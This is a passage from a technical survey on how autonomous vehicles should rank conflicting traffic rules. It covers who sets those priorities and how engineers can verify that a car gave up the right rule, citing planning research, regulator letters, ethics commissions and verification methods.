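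The system can treat stopping as one more plan and judge it by the same rules as the others. *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints* (Halder and Althoff, 2022) ranks 32 rules for a shuttle that follows a fixed path and can choose only its speed. A stationary shuttle breaks the rule on preserving traffic flow, which ranks 25th, and if it stands on a crossing it also breaks the 24th. Both rules rank so low that almost any danger justifies a stop. But keeping clear of emergency vehicles ranks sixth, and obeying red lights ranks 22nd, so a shuttle in an ambulance's path should drive through a red light if it can do so without a collision.

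There is one exception near the top of the list. The second rule requires the shuttle to stand still after any contact. A shuttle that has brushed against a parked car must then stay where it is, even if it is blocking an ambulance. Halder and Althoff say that they simplified some rules and don't claim legal completeness, so this may be an oversight. (Which of these rules should outrank which is a question for the next section.)

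Planners can also underestimate the harm of a long stop. Halder and Althoff add up violations over the length of the plan, so blocking a road for longer counts as worse. But if the plan covers only 3 seconds, the planner counts at most 3 seconds of a ten-minute blockage each time it plans. At each step, waiting a little longer may score better than a slightly risky way out. A designer could correct this by making the penalty for blocking the road grow with the time the car has already stood there.

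The fallback may not be able to apply the ranking. If the cameras have failed, the car can't tell whether an ambulance is behind it. The simple controller in a Simplex design is trustworthy partly because it doesn't make such judgements. A possible compromise is to prepare several fail-safe manoeuvres, such as stopping in the lane, pulling onto the shoulder and driving slowly to the next exit, and to choose among them at every planning step while the sensors still work. When something fails, the car carries out the latest choice.

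The fail-safe module also has to account for the rules. In *No More Traffic Tickets*, Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues (2025) criticise the common practice of scattering traffic rules implicitly across a car's software and recommend keeping them explicit and in one place. Otherwise, engineers may check a stop against the rule on collisions but overlook the rule on ambulances.

### Cars that stopped and cars that kept going

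In a letter on 8 July 2026, the head of the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), told the industry to fix a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. The letter describes cars that blocked ambulances and firefighters, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Local media reported that in late May a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to a burning apartment building. The Chinese column also mentions driverless cars that stalled in Wuhan and San Francisco in 2025 and 2026, but it gives no figures.

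The same letter describes the opposite failure. NHTSA had documented several cases in which driverless cars entered active emergency scenes or failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire or traffic cones. US investigators were also looking into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses that had their lights on. Making cars stop more readily might prevent some of these incidents, but it could also leave more cars in the way of ambulances.

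NHTSA's letter names no companies or specific incidents, so we can't tell from it how often either failure occurs. It also doesn't describe how the cars rank their rules. A car that blocks an ambulance may have failed to detect it, detected it but ranked it too low, had nowhere to go, or been locked after a fault. A better ranking would fix only the ranking error. NHTSA's description, an inability "to detect and appropriately respond", covers several of these causes.

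Two fatal crashes in 2025 involved stationary cars with a human driver. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, summarises both:

| Date | Place | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2025, about 9.25 pm | Interstate 4, Florida | A lorry clipped a Tesla that had stopped in the centre lane and pushed it into a second lorry. |
| 31 October 2025, just after 3 am | Loop 202, Arizona | A pickup truck hit the back of a stopped Tesla. |

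Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports to NHTSA list a driver-assistance system as engaged and the cars' speed as zero. A driver must supervise such a system, so these cases aren't evidence about how driverless cars fall back. The reports also don't establish that the system caused either stop.

Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* considers two explanations for the Florida crash. The system may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in place. If the system braked for a nonexistent obstacle, the car's priorities could still have been sound, because a car that ranks avoiding collisions first should brake for anything it classifies as an obstacle. Tesla has data that could show which explanation is right, but it redacted the crash description and software version from the public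 report.

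## Who should set the priorities, and how?

Every method so far takes the order of the rules as given. In *Blameless and Optimal Control under Prioritized Safety Constraints* (2023), for example, a sequence of actions is blameworthy if another available sequence would have kept the machine within a higher-priority safety set, and blameless otherwise. The user chooses the order of the sets. If a user ranks lane keeping above collision avoidance, a car is blameless when it stays in its lane and hits a pedestrian it could have avoided only by leaving the lane.

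Researchers have proposed taking the order from public regulation, from existing law, or from people's judgements about how cars should drive.

### A public order that manufacturers complete

Censi and colleagues introduced rulebooks while building self-driving cars. They argued that national and global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the most important priorities, those concerning safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Each manufacturer would then rank the remaining rules itself.

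One argument for this is that manufacturers have a financial interest in how the rules are ranked. In Censi and colleagues' experiment, putting the rule against at-fault collisions first made the car choose a faster crash that was someone else's fault. A company that pays for the crashes its cars cause might like that ranking more than its passengers would.

The public part of the order can also be small. Censi and colleagues expect a rulebook to need about 200 rules. These form 19,900 pairs, far too many to debate, but a dozen groups of rules form only 66. They treat only the top place of human safety as settled and leave every other priority among the groups open to discussion. Manufacturers can't overturn the public part if they only rank rules that the regulation left unranked or add new ones at the bottom.

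But they could still make it ineffective. As the highway-merging example showed, a three-second rule for following distance means little if a shortfall of two seconds is acceptable. A regulation would therefore have to specify how the important rules are scored and how much violation is acceptable, as well as how the rules are ranked.

A more modest proposal lets manufacturers set the order of priorities but makes them disclose it. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that NHTSA said in July 2026 it was speeding up work on the first US federal performance standards for automated vehicles. Tsipursky wants those standards to make manufacturers identify situations where ordinary driving rules may conflict with, for instance, a police officer's directions, and demonstrate what the car does in each. The public would get a plain-language "safety contract" describing this behaviour,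 so people could object to a priority but wouldn't get a vote on it.

### What an ethics commission was willing to rank

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) shows how far a public body might go in setting these priorities. The transport minister appointed it, and a former constitutional judge chaired it. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

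The Commission gives top priority to protecting human life. If a conflict is unavoidable, a car must accept damage to animals or property when this prevents injury to a person. In rulebook terms, this is a partial order that places people above both animals and property but does not rank those two against each other.

The Commission declines to rank one human life against another. It argues that such a decision depends on the actual situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people involved, so nobody can program it in a way that is ethically beyond question. It also sets limits on what designers may do:

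- They may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- They may not offset victims against one another, although general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- People who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who don't.

The second limit is hard to apply. If Censi and colleagues' kinetic-energy score adds up the energy over everyone the car hits, the planner will spare two people by hitting a third. Critics and designers could disagree about whether to call this offsetting victims or reducing the number of injuries.

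The car still has to act even if its priorities don't rank lives. If two plans tie on the collision rule, the car chooses between them using the next rule down, so lane keeping or even comfort could determine who gets hit. The Commission's main answer is to prevent dilemmas from arising, for example by driving defensively, improving brakes, and limiting cars to environments they can handle.

A European Commission expert group took a different approach in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). The group concedes that it may be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It would accept the outcome if it follows from the way the car distributes risk in all its driving, provided that this distribution is meant to improve safety and equality between categories of road users. For example, a car that habitually leaves cyclists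 too little room shifts risk onto them long before any emergency.

The group also regards traffic rules as a means to safety. It recommends working out when to change a rule for automated cars, when to let them break it, and when to hand that decision to a human.

Neither body held the broad public debate that Censi and colleagues have in mind. The German commission, for instance, met in five plenary sessions and consulted outside experts at a separate meeting.

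### Deriving the order from existing law

D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that the debate has largely taken place already. They see driving as a social contract whose terms legislators and courts have worked out over many years. It includes the traffic code, the duty of care (the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others), and the necessity defence, which can excuse someone who breaks a law to prevent a greater harm. They derive four principles for US roads:

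- **Principle 0**: The car keeps its duty of care to every road user. It may not breach the duty it owes to one to resolve a conflict with another.
- **Principle 1**: The car may set aside a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision. This applies only if no lawful manoeuvre would avoid the collision, following the rule would cause greater harm, and the manoeuvre doesn't breach the duty of care to anyone else.
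- **Principle 2A**: Otherwise, the car obeys explicit traffic rules.
- **Principle 2B**: Where a rule calls for judgement, with words such as "practicable", the car chooses manoeuvres that help it or others make progress, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

Principle 1 follows the necessity defence closely. In Florida, the defence requires that the danger was real and imminent, that the driver did not intentionally cause it, that there was no reasonable alternative, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. Courts sometimes rule on specific manoeuvres too. The highest criminal court in Texas held that leaving a lane is not an offence if it is a prudent way to avoid a fallen branch or a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane.

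This approach has several advantages. The priorities come from institutions that already have the authority to set them, and engineers don't have to weigh one person's life against another's. It also gives legislators direct control. Many human drivers ignore a new speed limit, but cars that follow the code would all obey it.

### Crossing a solid line

The principles can be tested on a car that can only get past something in its lane by crossing a solid line. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when a pedestrian steps out 22 metres ahead. It needs 25 metres to stop, so if it only brakes, it hits the pedestrian at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). It needs 20 metres to pull out, so it could cross the line in time.

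| Situation | Deciding principle | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, other lane empty | 1 | crosses the line and then returns |
| Pedestrian ahead, oncoming car too close | 0 | stays in its lane, brakes fully and hits the pedestrian |
| Broken-down vehicle, time to stop, code allows crossing to pass an obstruction | 2B | crosses when this is reasonably safe |
| Broken-down vehicle, time to stop, code has no such exception | 2A | waits |

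The last two rows differ only in the wording of the traffic code. Halder and colleagues' ranking puts progress above lane keeping, so their car would pass the vehicle in both cases. D'Amato and colleagues accept that strict compliance may reduce mobility. They want developers who think a rule obstructs traffic without improving safety to take it up with the regulator instead of programming the car to ignore it.

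To implement the principles, D'Amato and colleagues put two safety boundaries around the car. The outer one marks the distance that its duty of care requires, and the inner one marks a collision. When a collision is imminent, the planner looks for a plan that avoids it and gives up its other requirements in a fixed order:

1. It first tries to keep the required distance from everyone and obey the traffic code.
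2. If that fails, it may come too close to whatever caused the danger, but it still obeys the code.
3. If that fails too, it may break the code. It must still keep its distance from everyone else, and it must expect to be back in compliance, or in a safe state, by the end of the plan.
4. If no plan avoids the collision, it brakes and steers as hard as necessary to lessen the impact, still without endangering anyone else.

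This strict ranking puts the duty to uninvolved people first, which can have harsh results. Suppose the car could pass between the pedestrian and the oncoming car without touching either, but would come within 60 centimetres of the oncoming car when its duty of care requires a metre. The third step rules this out, so the car hits the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that too large a boundary can rule out useful evasive manoeuvres. The size of the boundary therefore matters as much as the principles, and the law doesn't specify it in metres.

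### Where the law runs out

Traffic codes rarely specify which of two duties takes priority. Some rules do include exceptions, such as a ban on stopping in an intersection that doesn't apply when a car must stop to avoid a conflict with other traffic. But if a code requires cars both to wait at red lights and to make way for ambulances, and doesn't specify which rule takes priority, Principle 2A doesn't resolve the conflict. Principle 1 doesn't help either, because a blocked ambulance isn't an imminent collision.

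Court decisions fill only some of the gaps. Few traffic violations reach an appeals court, and a ruling in one state doesn't bind the courts of another. A judge or jury also decides after the event whether a violation was necessary, based on the circumstances of that case.

Under German law, a driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving concludes that such judgements can't readily be turned into general rules and programmed in advance. D'Amato and colleagues think that translating the law into rules is straightforward, but only because they simplify the law. The necessity defence weighs the harm avoided against the harm caused, whereas their version depends only on whether there will be a collision. A car following it would therefore hit a pedestrian to avoid scraping an oncoming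 lorry.

### Asking people which drive is more reasonable

Another option is to infer priorities from people's preferences. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, showed people pairs of videos in which a simulated car drove through the same traffic scene in two ways, and asked which drive was more reasonable. They built 576 drives in 92 scenes and collected 40,560 answers from 65 people on 1,682 pairs, about 24 answers per pair.

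Helou and colleagues scored each drive on 14 rules. They also gave each drive a single score based on all the answers, which determined the "correct" choice for each pair. Experts who hadn't seen the answers ranked the rules in a rulebook, putting collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the top. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, so a small decision tree trained on the answers decided those. The researchers compared this combination with models that learned entirely from the answers, and tested every model on scenes not used to train it.

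| Model | All pairs | Pairs with a majority of at most 60% | Pairs with a majority above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of violations) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Experts' rulebook with a small decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The typical annotator agreed with the correct choice 84.1% of the time. The experts' ranking did almost as well as the best learned model and about as well as learned weights. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to write priorities by hand, but the study covered only sunny weather on roads without cyclists or traffic lights.

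The answers were perhaps most useful for finding mistakes in the rulebook. In one pair, the first drive passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, while the second strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook favoured the first because it ranks driving on the correct side above keeping clear of other vehicles, but all 14 annotators chose the second. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring small violations of a higher-ranked rule, below a threshold that could be learned from data. The answers also suggested that one rule required too much distance from pedestrians on the pavement, and that a rule about pedestrians in the road didn't depend enough on speed.

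Learning everything from the answers was riskier. In another pair of drives, one hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user and the other hit a vehicle. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the collision with the vehicle, but both the random forest and the logistic regression chose the other drive. The most accurate model overall therefore made a mistake that the rulebook prevents.

The choice between hitting a pedestrian and hitting another vehicle depends on who sets the priorities. Most annotators and the experts' rulebook would have a car hit another vehicle to spare a pedestrian. Under Principle 0, however, a car may not swerve into an oncoming vehicle to avoid a pedestrian who has stepped into its lane.

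### Whose judgements count?

The annotators in the study faced none of the risks they were judging. They were also required to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America, which excluded people who get around mainly on foot. A pedestrian who has had cars pass half a metre away might judge the same video differently. Helou and colleagues add that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation, and that their videos didn't always show clearly whether there was a collision. Some of the five people who chose the drive that hit the pedestrian may not have noticed the impact.

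A larger sample would give a more precise measure of biases that many people share, but it would not remove them. D'Amato and colleagues point to the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked people who should die in unavoidable crashes. US participants tended to prefer sacrificing people who were elderly or obese or had criminal records. The German commission prohibits at least the distinctions based on age and physical constitution.

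Majorities may not even have a consistent order. Suppose three equally large groups rank three rules like this:

| Group | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clearance | lane keeping | progress |
| B | lane keeping | progress | clearance |
| C | progress | clearance | lane keeping |

Two thirds of these people rank clearance above lane keeping, two thirds rank lane keeping above progress, and two thirds rank progress above clearance. Each person has a clear ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. A method that gives each option a single score, as Helou and colleagues' does for drives, can't represent this cycle. It returns an order or a tie, which doesn't show the disagreement.

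### Learning weights without changing what counts as safe

Karagulle and colleagues keep people's preferences from redefining safety by using weighted signal temporal logic (WSTL). In their 2025 method, an expert first writes the safety requirements and the task as a formula. People then compare pairs of trajectories, and the algorithm looks for the positive weights that reproduce as many of their choices as possible:

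$$\max_{w > 0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{P} \mathbf{1}\big[\,r_w(\sigma_i) > r_w(\sigma_i')\,\big].$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the trajectory that someone preferred in pair $i$, $\sigma_i'$ is the other one, and $r_w$ is the weighted robustness. The term in the sum is 1 if the weights put the pair in the preferred order and 0 otherwise. With positive weights, a trajectory that violates the formula can't rank higher than one that satisfies it, so if someone prefers the unsafe trajectory, the algorithm counts that choice as an error.

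The best weights are hard to find because the formula multiplies them by scores inside nested minimums and maximums. Karagulle and colleagues simplify the problem in two steps. Suppose a rule requires a signal to be between 0 and 5 at some moment from second 3 to second 5, and the signal is −1, 4 and 2 at seconds 3, 4 and 5. The scores are then −1, 1 and 2.

1. **Pruning**: The signal keeps the rule, so its score is positive, and the −1 can never be the maximum, whatever its weight. The algorithm discards it, which leaves $\max(w_4,\ 2w_5)$.
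2. **Taking logarithms**: This turns multiplication into addition, giving $\max(\log w_4,\ \log w_5 + \log 2)$. Logarithms don't change which of two positive numbers is larger, so the best weights stay the same.

The result is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. Earlier methods, which tried random weights or followed gradients, could miss the best solution.

In the first test, Karagulle and colleagues generated five pairs of trajectories for a simulated robot and made up three sets of preferences. Reversing a single preference was enough to change the path that the robot took. The second test used the Formula 1 race at Monza. The formula described a good race through starting position, lap times, pit stops, the gap to the car ahead and laps completed. The algorithm learned weights from the finishing orders of 2021, 2022 and 2024 and predicted the order of 2025. The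 table gives the share of pairs of cars it put in the right order:

| Cars included | Formula | Training races | 2025 race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that finished | full | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| Only those that finished | without lap times | 93.9% | 81.7% |
| All | full | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| All | without lap times | 90.2% | 64.7% |

The better fit to past races didn't always lead to better predictions. For the cars that finished, picking the best of 10,000 random sets of weights averaged 82.5% accuracy on the 2025 race, slightly better than the new method. When all cars were included, leaving lap times out of the formula improved the fit to the training races but lowered accuracy on the 2025 race by about 20 percentage points. The expert who writes the formula may therefore matter more than the people whose choices set the weights.

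The learned priorities also depended on which cars were in the data. Starting position mattered most among the cars that finished, but with all cars included, lap times came first and starting position third. Similarly, leaving crashes out of driving data might change which rule appears most important.

Karagulle and colleagues present the race as a proof of concept, and finishing orders aren't human judgements. Neither test shows that the method can learn what people want from a car. The safety guarantee also doesn't help when every plan breaks the formula. It is safer to fix the order of the top rules and learn only the details below them. Censi and colleagues suggest, for example, using local driving data to learn the minimum clearance from obstacles while the safety rules stay at the top.

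### How easily an order slips

Whoever sets the priorities has to write them down correctly, and others have to understand them. Karagulle and colleagues list the need for expertise in temporal logic as a limitation of their method. Small differences between formulas are easy to miss. For example, "eventually always in the lane" means that the car at some point returns to the lane for good, while "always eventually in the lane" lets it leave again and again as long as it keeps coming back. A citizen in a public consultation could easily approve one while intending the other.

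Plain language doesn't prevent mistakes either. In their introduction, Arnström and Garofalo rank avoiding collisions above staying on the road, but in their driving experiment they rank staying on the road above avoiding the obstacles. If a car can't avoid an obstacle without leaving the road, it should leave the road under the first order and hit the obstacle under the second.

Arnström and Garofalo don't comment on the reversal. It does no harm in their experiment, which tests a solver with simplified obstacles. A steep drop beside the road, for example, might even justify the second order. But their solver would carry out either order equally well, so it can't detect that someone has swapped two levels.

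People are more likely to notice such a swap when watching a scene than when reading a list. Before adopting a priority order, a regulator could simulate how a car would follow it in a few dozen conflicts between rules and show the results to the public, including pedestrians and cyclists. One of the scenes should include an obstacle at the edge of the road.

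## How can one verify that the right rule was given up?

A car's log shows that it spent six seconds outside its lane while passing a broken-down vehicle. Whether this was a mistake depends on how the rules are ranked and on what else the car could have done. To verify that a controller gives up the right rules, engineers have to show three things:

- **Sound ranking**: the priorities contain no cycles, and they cover every pair of rules that can conflict.
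- **Known conflicts**: the engineers know in which situations no plan keeps every rule.
- **Justified violations**: the controller breaks a rule only when no available plan would have kept it without harming a more important one.

With a full ranking, engineers can write the requirement of justified violations as an inequality. Let $c_i(\pi, x, w)$ be the violation cost of rule $i$ when controller $\pi$ starts in state $x$ and meets events $w$, such as other drivers' movements. Let $c_i^*(x, w)$ be the sequential method's result for rule $i$ in the same situation, which is the smallest violation possible without doing worse on a more important rule. The controller's violations are justified if

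$$c_i(\pi, x, w) \le c_i^*(x, w) + \varepsilon_i \quad\text{for every } i,\ x \text{ and } w,$$

where $\varepsilon_i$ is a tolerance in the rule's own units.

The inequality has to hold for each rule separately. If engineers added the tolerances and then compared the two lists of costs lexicographically, a controller just under the limit on the top rule would pass no matter how badly it violated the others.

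### Why this is harder than ordinary safety verification

In ordinary safety verification, a controller fails if it ever does something forbidden, such as hitting an obstacle, so one recorded crash is enough to show failure. When the controller cannot keep every rule, a crash counts against it only if another plan would have avoided the crash, and the log contains nothing about plans the car didn't try. Proving that a violation was justified requires ruling out every alternative, because a single better plan would show that it was unjustified.

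Engineers also have to decide what information the alternative plans may use. Xiao and colleagues ran two planners on the same three scenes. One knew every road user's movements in advance, and the other saw only 20 metres around the car. The planner with the limited view violated the minimum-speed rule more in every scene, by 0.18 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. A controller with ordinary sensors could therefore fail a comparison with plans made in hindsight, however well it used its data. A tolerance of 0.25 would let it pass, but would also allow needless violations of that size. It is fairer to give the alternative plans the same sensor data as the controller.

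### Checking the ranking

A computer can search even 200 rules for cycles in well under a second, and it can list unranked pairs just as quickly.

A missing rule is harder to spot. In one of Xiao and colleagues' scenes, the best plan under their ranking was to stop behind a parked vehicle and stay there, because the ranking had no rule about reaching the destination. They say the completeness of such a ranking is a subject of current research.

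The wording of the rules matters too. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalised 19 driving rules and sorted them into seven groups. The 19 rules have more than $10^{35}$ possible orders, while the seven groups have only 5,040 strict rankings. The group ranking agreed with 80.9% of the human judgements collected by Helou and colleagues, slightly more than the earlier experts' rulebook did.

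Chang and colleagues then changed how the rules classify nearby vehicles as ahead, left or right of the car. This changed the preferred drive in only 23 comparisons, but it changed the deciding rule in 251. Two versions of a rulebook can thus lead to nearly the same choice of drives based on different rules, so an investigator needs the exact version the car used to determine which rule it gave up.

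### Finding the conflicts

Reachability analysis can find conflicts by computing the set of starting states from which some plan keeps all the rules. From any state outside that set, the controller has to break at least one rule.

Computing the set of states from which each rule can be kept and taking the overlap doesn't show whether all the rules can be kept together. Suppose a robot must visit two places within 10 seconds, one 8 metres to its left and the other 8 metres to its right, at up to 1 metre per second. It can reach either in time but not both, so its starting state is in both individual sets but outside the joint set. In such states, the rules conflict only in combination.

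*Signal Temporal Logic Evaluation and Synthesis Using Deep Reachability Analysis* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) computes the joint set by considering every order in which a simulated robot could visit its targets. The robot has four state variables, two for position and two for velocity. An exact solver took 39.5 seconds to compute the set, while a neural network trained on the solver's results took 0.038 seconds. In a test with 100 random starting states, a planner found a valid plan from every state inside the learned set and from none outside it.

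The network is fast enough to warn a robot of a conflict while it is moving, but it has no proven error bound, and the method assumes that nothing disturbs the robot. With five targets, there would also be 120 orders to check. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a way to get proofs from learned functions. A network learns a function from samples, and a solver checks that the function meets the conditions of a proof for all states. This requires a known model of the system.

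### When bounds settle the question

Engineers can sometimes prove that violations are justified without finding the best plan. They need an upper bound $U_i$ on the controller's violation of each rule and a lower bound $L_i$ on the violation by any plan that does as well as possible on the higher-priority rules. If $U_i - L_i \le \varepsilon_i$ for every rule, the controller violates each rule by at most $\varepsilon_i$ more than any such plan would.

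Reachability analysis can supply the upper bound. It starts with a set of possible states and computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the controller could lead to under bounded disturbances, plus a few it could not. A proof about the whole set therefore covers every run, as *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) explains. If the lowest robustness in the set is −1.35, the violation is at most 1.35.

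Suppose a car must keep half a metre from other vehicles, get past obstructions within 30 seconds and stay in its lane, in that order of importance. A broken-down vehicle leaves 1.2 metres of the lane free on its left. The car is 1.9 metres wide and needs another half metre of clearance, so passing on the left puts it at least 1.2 metres over the line. Passing on the right would take it even further out of the lane. The lower bound on the lane-keeping violation is therefore 1.2 metres.

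Suppose reachability analysis proves that the car always keeps its clearance, always gets past in time, and is never more than 1.35 metres over the line. The car then never violates the first two rules, so no plan can do better on those. It crosses the line by at most 0.15 metres more than the minimum necessary, so with a tolerance of 0.2 metres, its violation of the third rule is justified.

| Evidence | Car's distance over the line | Best plan's distance | Avoidable part | Verdict |
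|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight bounds | at most 1.35 m | at least 1.2 m | at most 0.15 m | justified |
| Loose bounds | at most 2.6 m | at least 1.2 m | at most 1.4 m | undecided |
| A recorded run and a better plan | 2.0 m | at most 1.25 m | at least 0.75 m | unjustified |

In the second row, the same car may behave just as well, but the analysis shows only that it is between 0.5 and 2.6 metres over the line. At 0.5 metres it would overlap the broken-down vehicle by 0.2 metres, so the analysis can't rule out a collision. The engineers need a tighter analysis or a real counterexample like the one in the third row.

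The bounds loosen quickly as the analysed run gets longer. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compared NNV 2.0, a popular tool that propagates sets, with a more exact grid method on a simulated rover with a neural controller and one obstacle. The region that NNV could not prove safe was 1.9 times as large as the grid method's for a half-second run and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second run. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

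*RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) bounds the robustness of sets of behaviours and classifies each set as safe, unsafe or uncertain. It discards the safe sets and searches the unsafe and uncertain ones for actual violations, which cut the search time by up to 98.27% in tests on a water tank and a car engine. The method analyses hand-written control programs and uses a neural network only to model the machine and the rule. Like the other methods in this group, it determines whether a rule can be broken, but not whether a better plan existed.

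### Computing the best achievable outcome

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid method in that comparison, can compute the best achievable outcome directly. Let $l(x)$ be the safety margin in state $x$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, with negative values for a violation. The method computes

$$V(x) = \max_{u}\ \min_{d}\ \min_{t}\ l(x_t),$$

where $u$ is the control, $d$ is the disturbance, and $x_t$ is the state at time $t$. If $V(x) = -0.5$, no controller that starts in $x$ can guarantee a violation smaller than 0.5. Fixing the controller and repeating the calculation gives its own worst case, $V_\pi(x)$. If both are negative, $V(x) - V_\pi(x)$ is how much of the controller's worst violation was avoidable.

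Lin, Pinto and Bansal calculate the worst case for fixed controllers whose sensors make errors. One controller steers a taxiing aircraft, using a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. The aircraft must stay within 10 metres of the runway's centreline for 20 seconds. They prove that it will if the network's errors stay within bounds that cover 99.68% of the errors on test images. With bounds that cover 99.7%, the original controller could let the aircraft leave the runway. This failure was avoidable, because controllers with different steering gains would keep the aircraft on the runway under the same bounds.

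| System | State variables | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing aircraft | 3 | worst case on about a million grid points | up to 2 seconds |
| Rover with a neural controller | 3, plus time | bounds on the network's output at 100 million points | about 30 minutes |
| The same rover | 3, plus time | worst case, given those bounds | about 20 seconds |

The grid limits the method to small systems. Xiao and colleagues' car model has seven state variables, not counting other road users. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid would have $10^{14}$ points and take 400 terabytes to store at four bytes per point.

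Comparing worst cases also doesn't prove the inequality for every run. Suppose the worst disturbance forces every controller to violate a rule by 0.5 metres. A controller that always violates it by that much, even on a calm day when it could have kept the rule, has the same worst case as the best controller. The standard calculation of $V$ assumes that the controller knows its true state, so a controller with a noisy camera may be unable to achieve that value. Each of these case studies has only one safety rule. With several ranked rules, engineers would have to repeat the calculation for each one, as in the sequential method.

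### Searching for a better plan

To check a recorded trajectory, Xiao and colleagues score it, then run a planner that may relax rules in various combinations. The trajectory fails if the planner finds one that ranks higher. In one scene, a trajectory that violated only the minimum-speed rule scored 0.682 and failed because the planner found one with a lower score, 0.539.

In another scene, the car had given up the wrong rule. It came slightly too close to a moving vehicle (a violation of 0.01) and left its lane (0.025). The planner found a trajectory in which the car kept the required distance by driving much more slowly. This trajectory violated the minimum-speed rule by 0.742 and the lane-keeping rule by 0.028, but both rank below the distance rule.

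Many engineers would hesitate to fail a car over a violation of 0.01. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may reject too many trajectories and suggest a "provisional pass" that leads to further investigation. A tolerance for each rule would serve the same purpose. A pass doesn't prove that a violation was justified, because the planner may have missed a better trajectory. In the notation above, the planner gives only an upper bound on the best achievable violation, which is enough to prove that some violations were unjustified.

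Falsification searches for situations in which a controller breaks its rules. Chang and colleagues tested a hand-written planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning in 200 common traffic scenes and 27 near-accidents based on Californian collision reports. For each scene, the search tried 30 combinations of speeds, distances and other settings, each taking about 20 seconds. Running them one after another would take roughly 38 hours per controller.

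Between 76.6% and 99.3% of the runs broke at least one rule, depending on the controller and the type of scene. These figures include minor and justified violations, so they are not error rates. Chang and colleagues also scored each run by the importance of the rules it broke, from 0 for none to 1 for all. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the trained policy averaged 0.25 and the hand-written planner 0.47, so the trained policy tended to break fewer or less important rules.

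To find wrong choices, falsification should look for the largest difference between the controller's violation and that of the best plan a planner can find in the same situation. If it looks only for the worst violations, it will tend to find situations where even a perfect controller would do badly. *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) notes that two failures can be unranked under a partial ranking, so the difference may not be a single number. Falsification can reveal conflicts and unjustified violations, but it can't prove that there are no more.

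### Statistical guarantees

If 300 random test runs contain no unjustified violation, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of runs from the same source contain one. But sampling can miss rare failures. For a version of the rover with a conventional controller, Lin, Pinto and Bansal simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point with random sensor errors. Their estimates of which states could lead to a crash settled after 1,000 runs per point, yet missed many states from which the worst errors would cause one.

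Conformal prediction turns a set of test runs into a limit for the next one. Engineers give each run a score $s$, sort the $n$ scores from smallest to largest, and take the one in position $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$. Then

$$\Pr\big(s_{\text{new}} \le s_{(k)}\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

provided that the new run comes from the same source as the test runs. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) uses conformal prediction to check whether a neural controller reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states.

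The same method could test whether violations are justified. A run's score would be its largest avoidable violation, with each rule's violation divided by that rule's tolerance, and the run would pass if its score is at most 1. With 199 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is the 190th smallest score. If that is 0.8, the next run passes with probability at least 95%. Engineers would have to calculate the avoidable part from a lower bound on the best plan's violation, because a planner that fails to find the best plan makes the controller look better than it is.

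*Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) argues that the score should cover a whole run, because a guarantee for one fixed moment could fail at the moments when the controller relies on it. The paper also notes that using the results to adjust the controller changes the runs it produces, so the guarantee then holds only approximately and engineers have to check it with new tests.

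This guarantee can hold even if every failure occurs in a conflict between rules, as can a limit on average cost in training. Engineers should therefore test conflicts separately, although staged conflicts may differ from those on the road.

### ROVER

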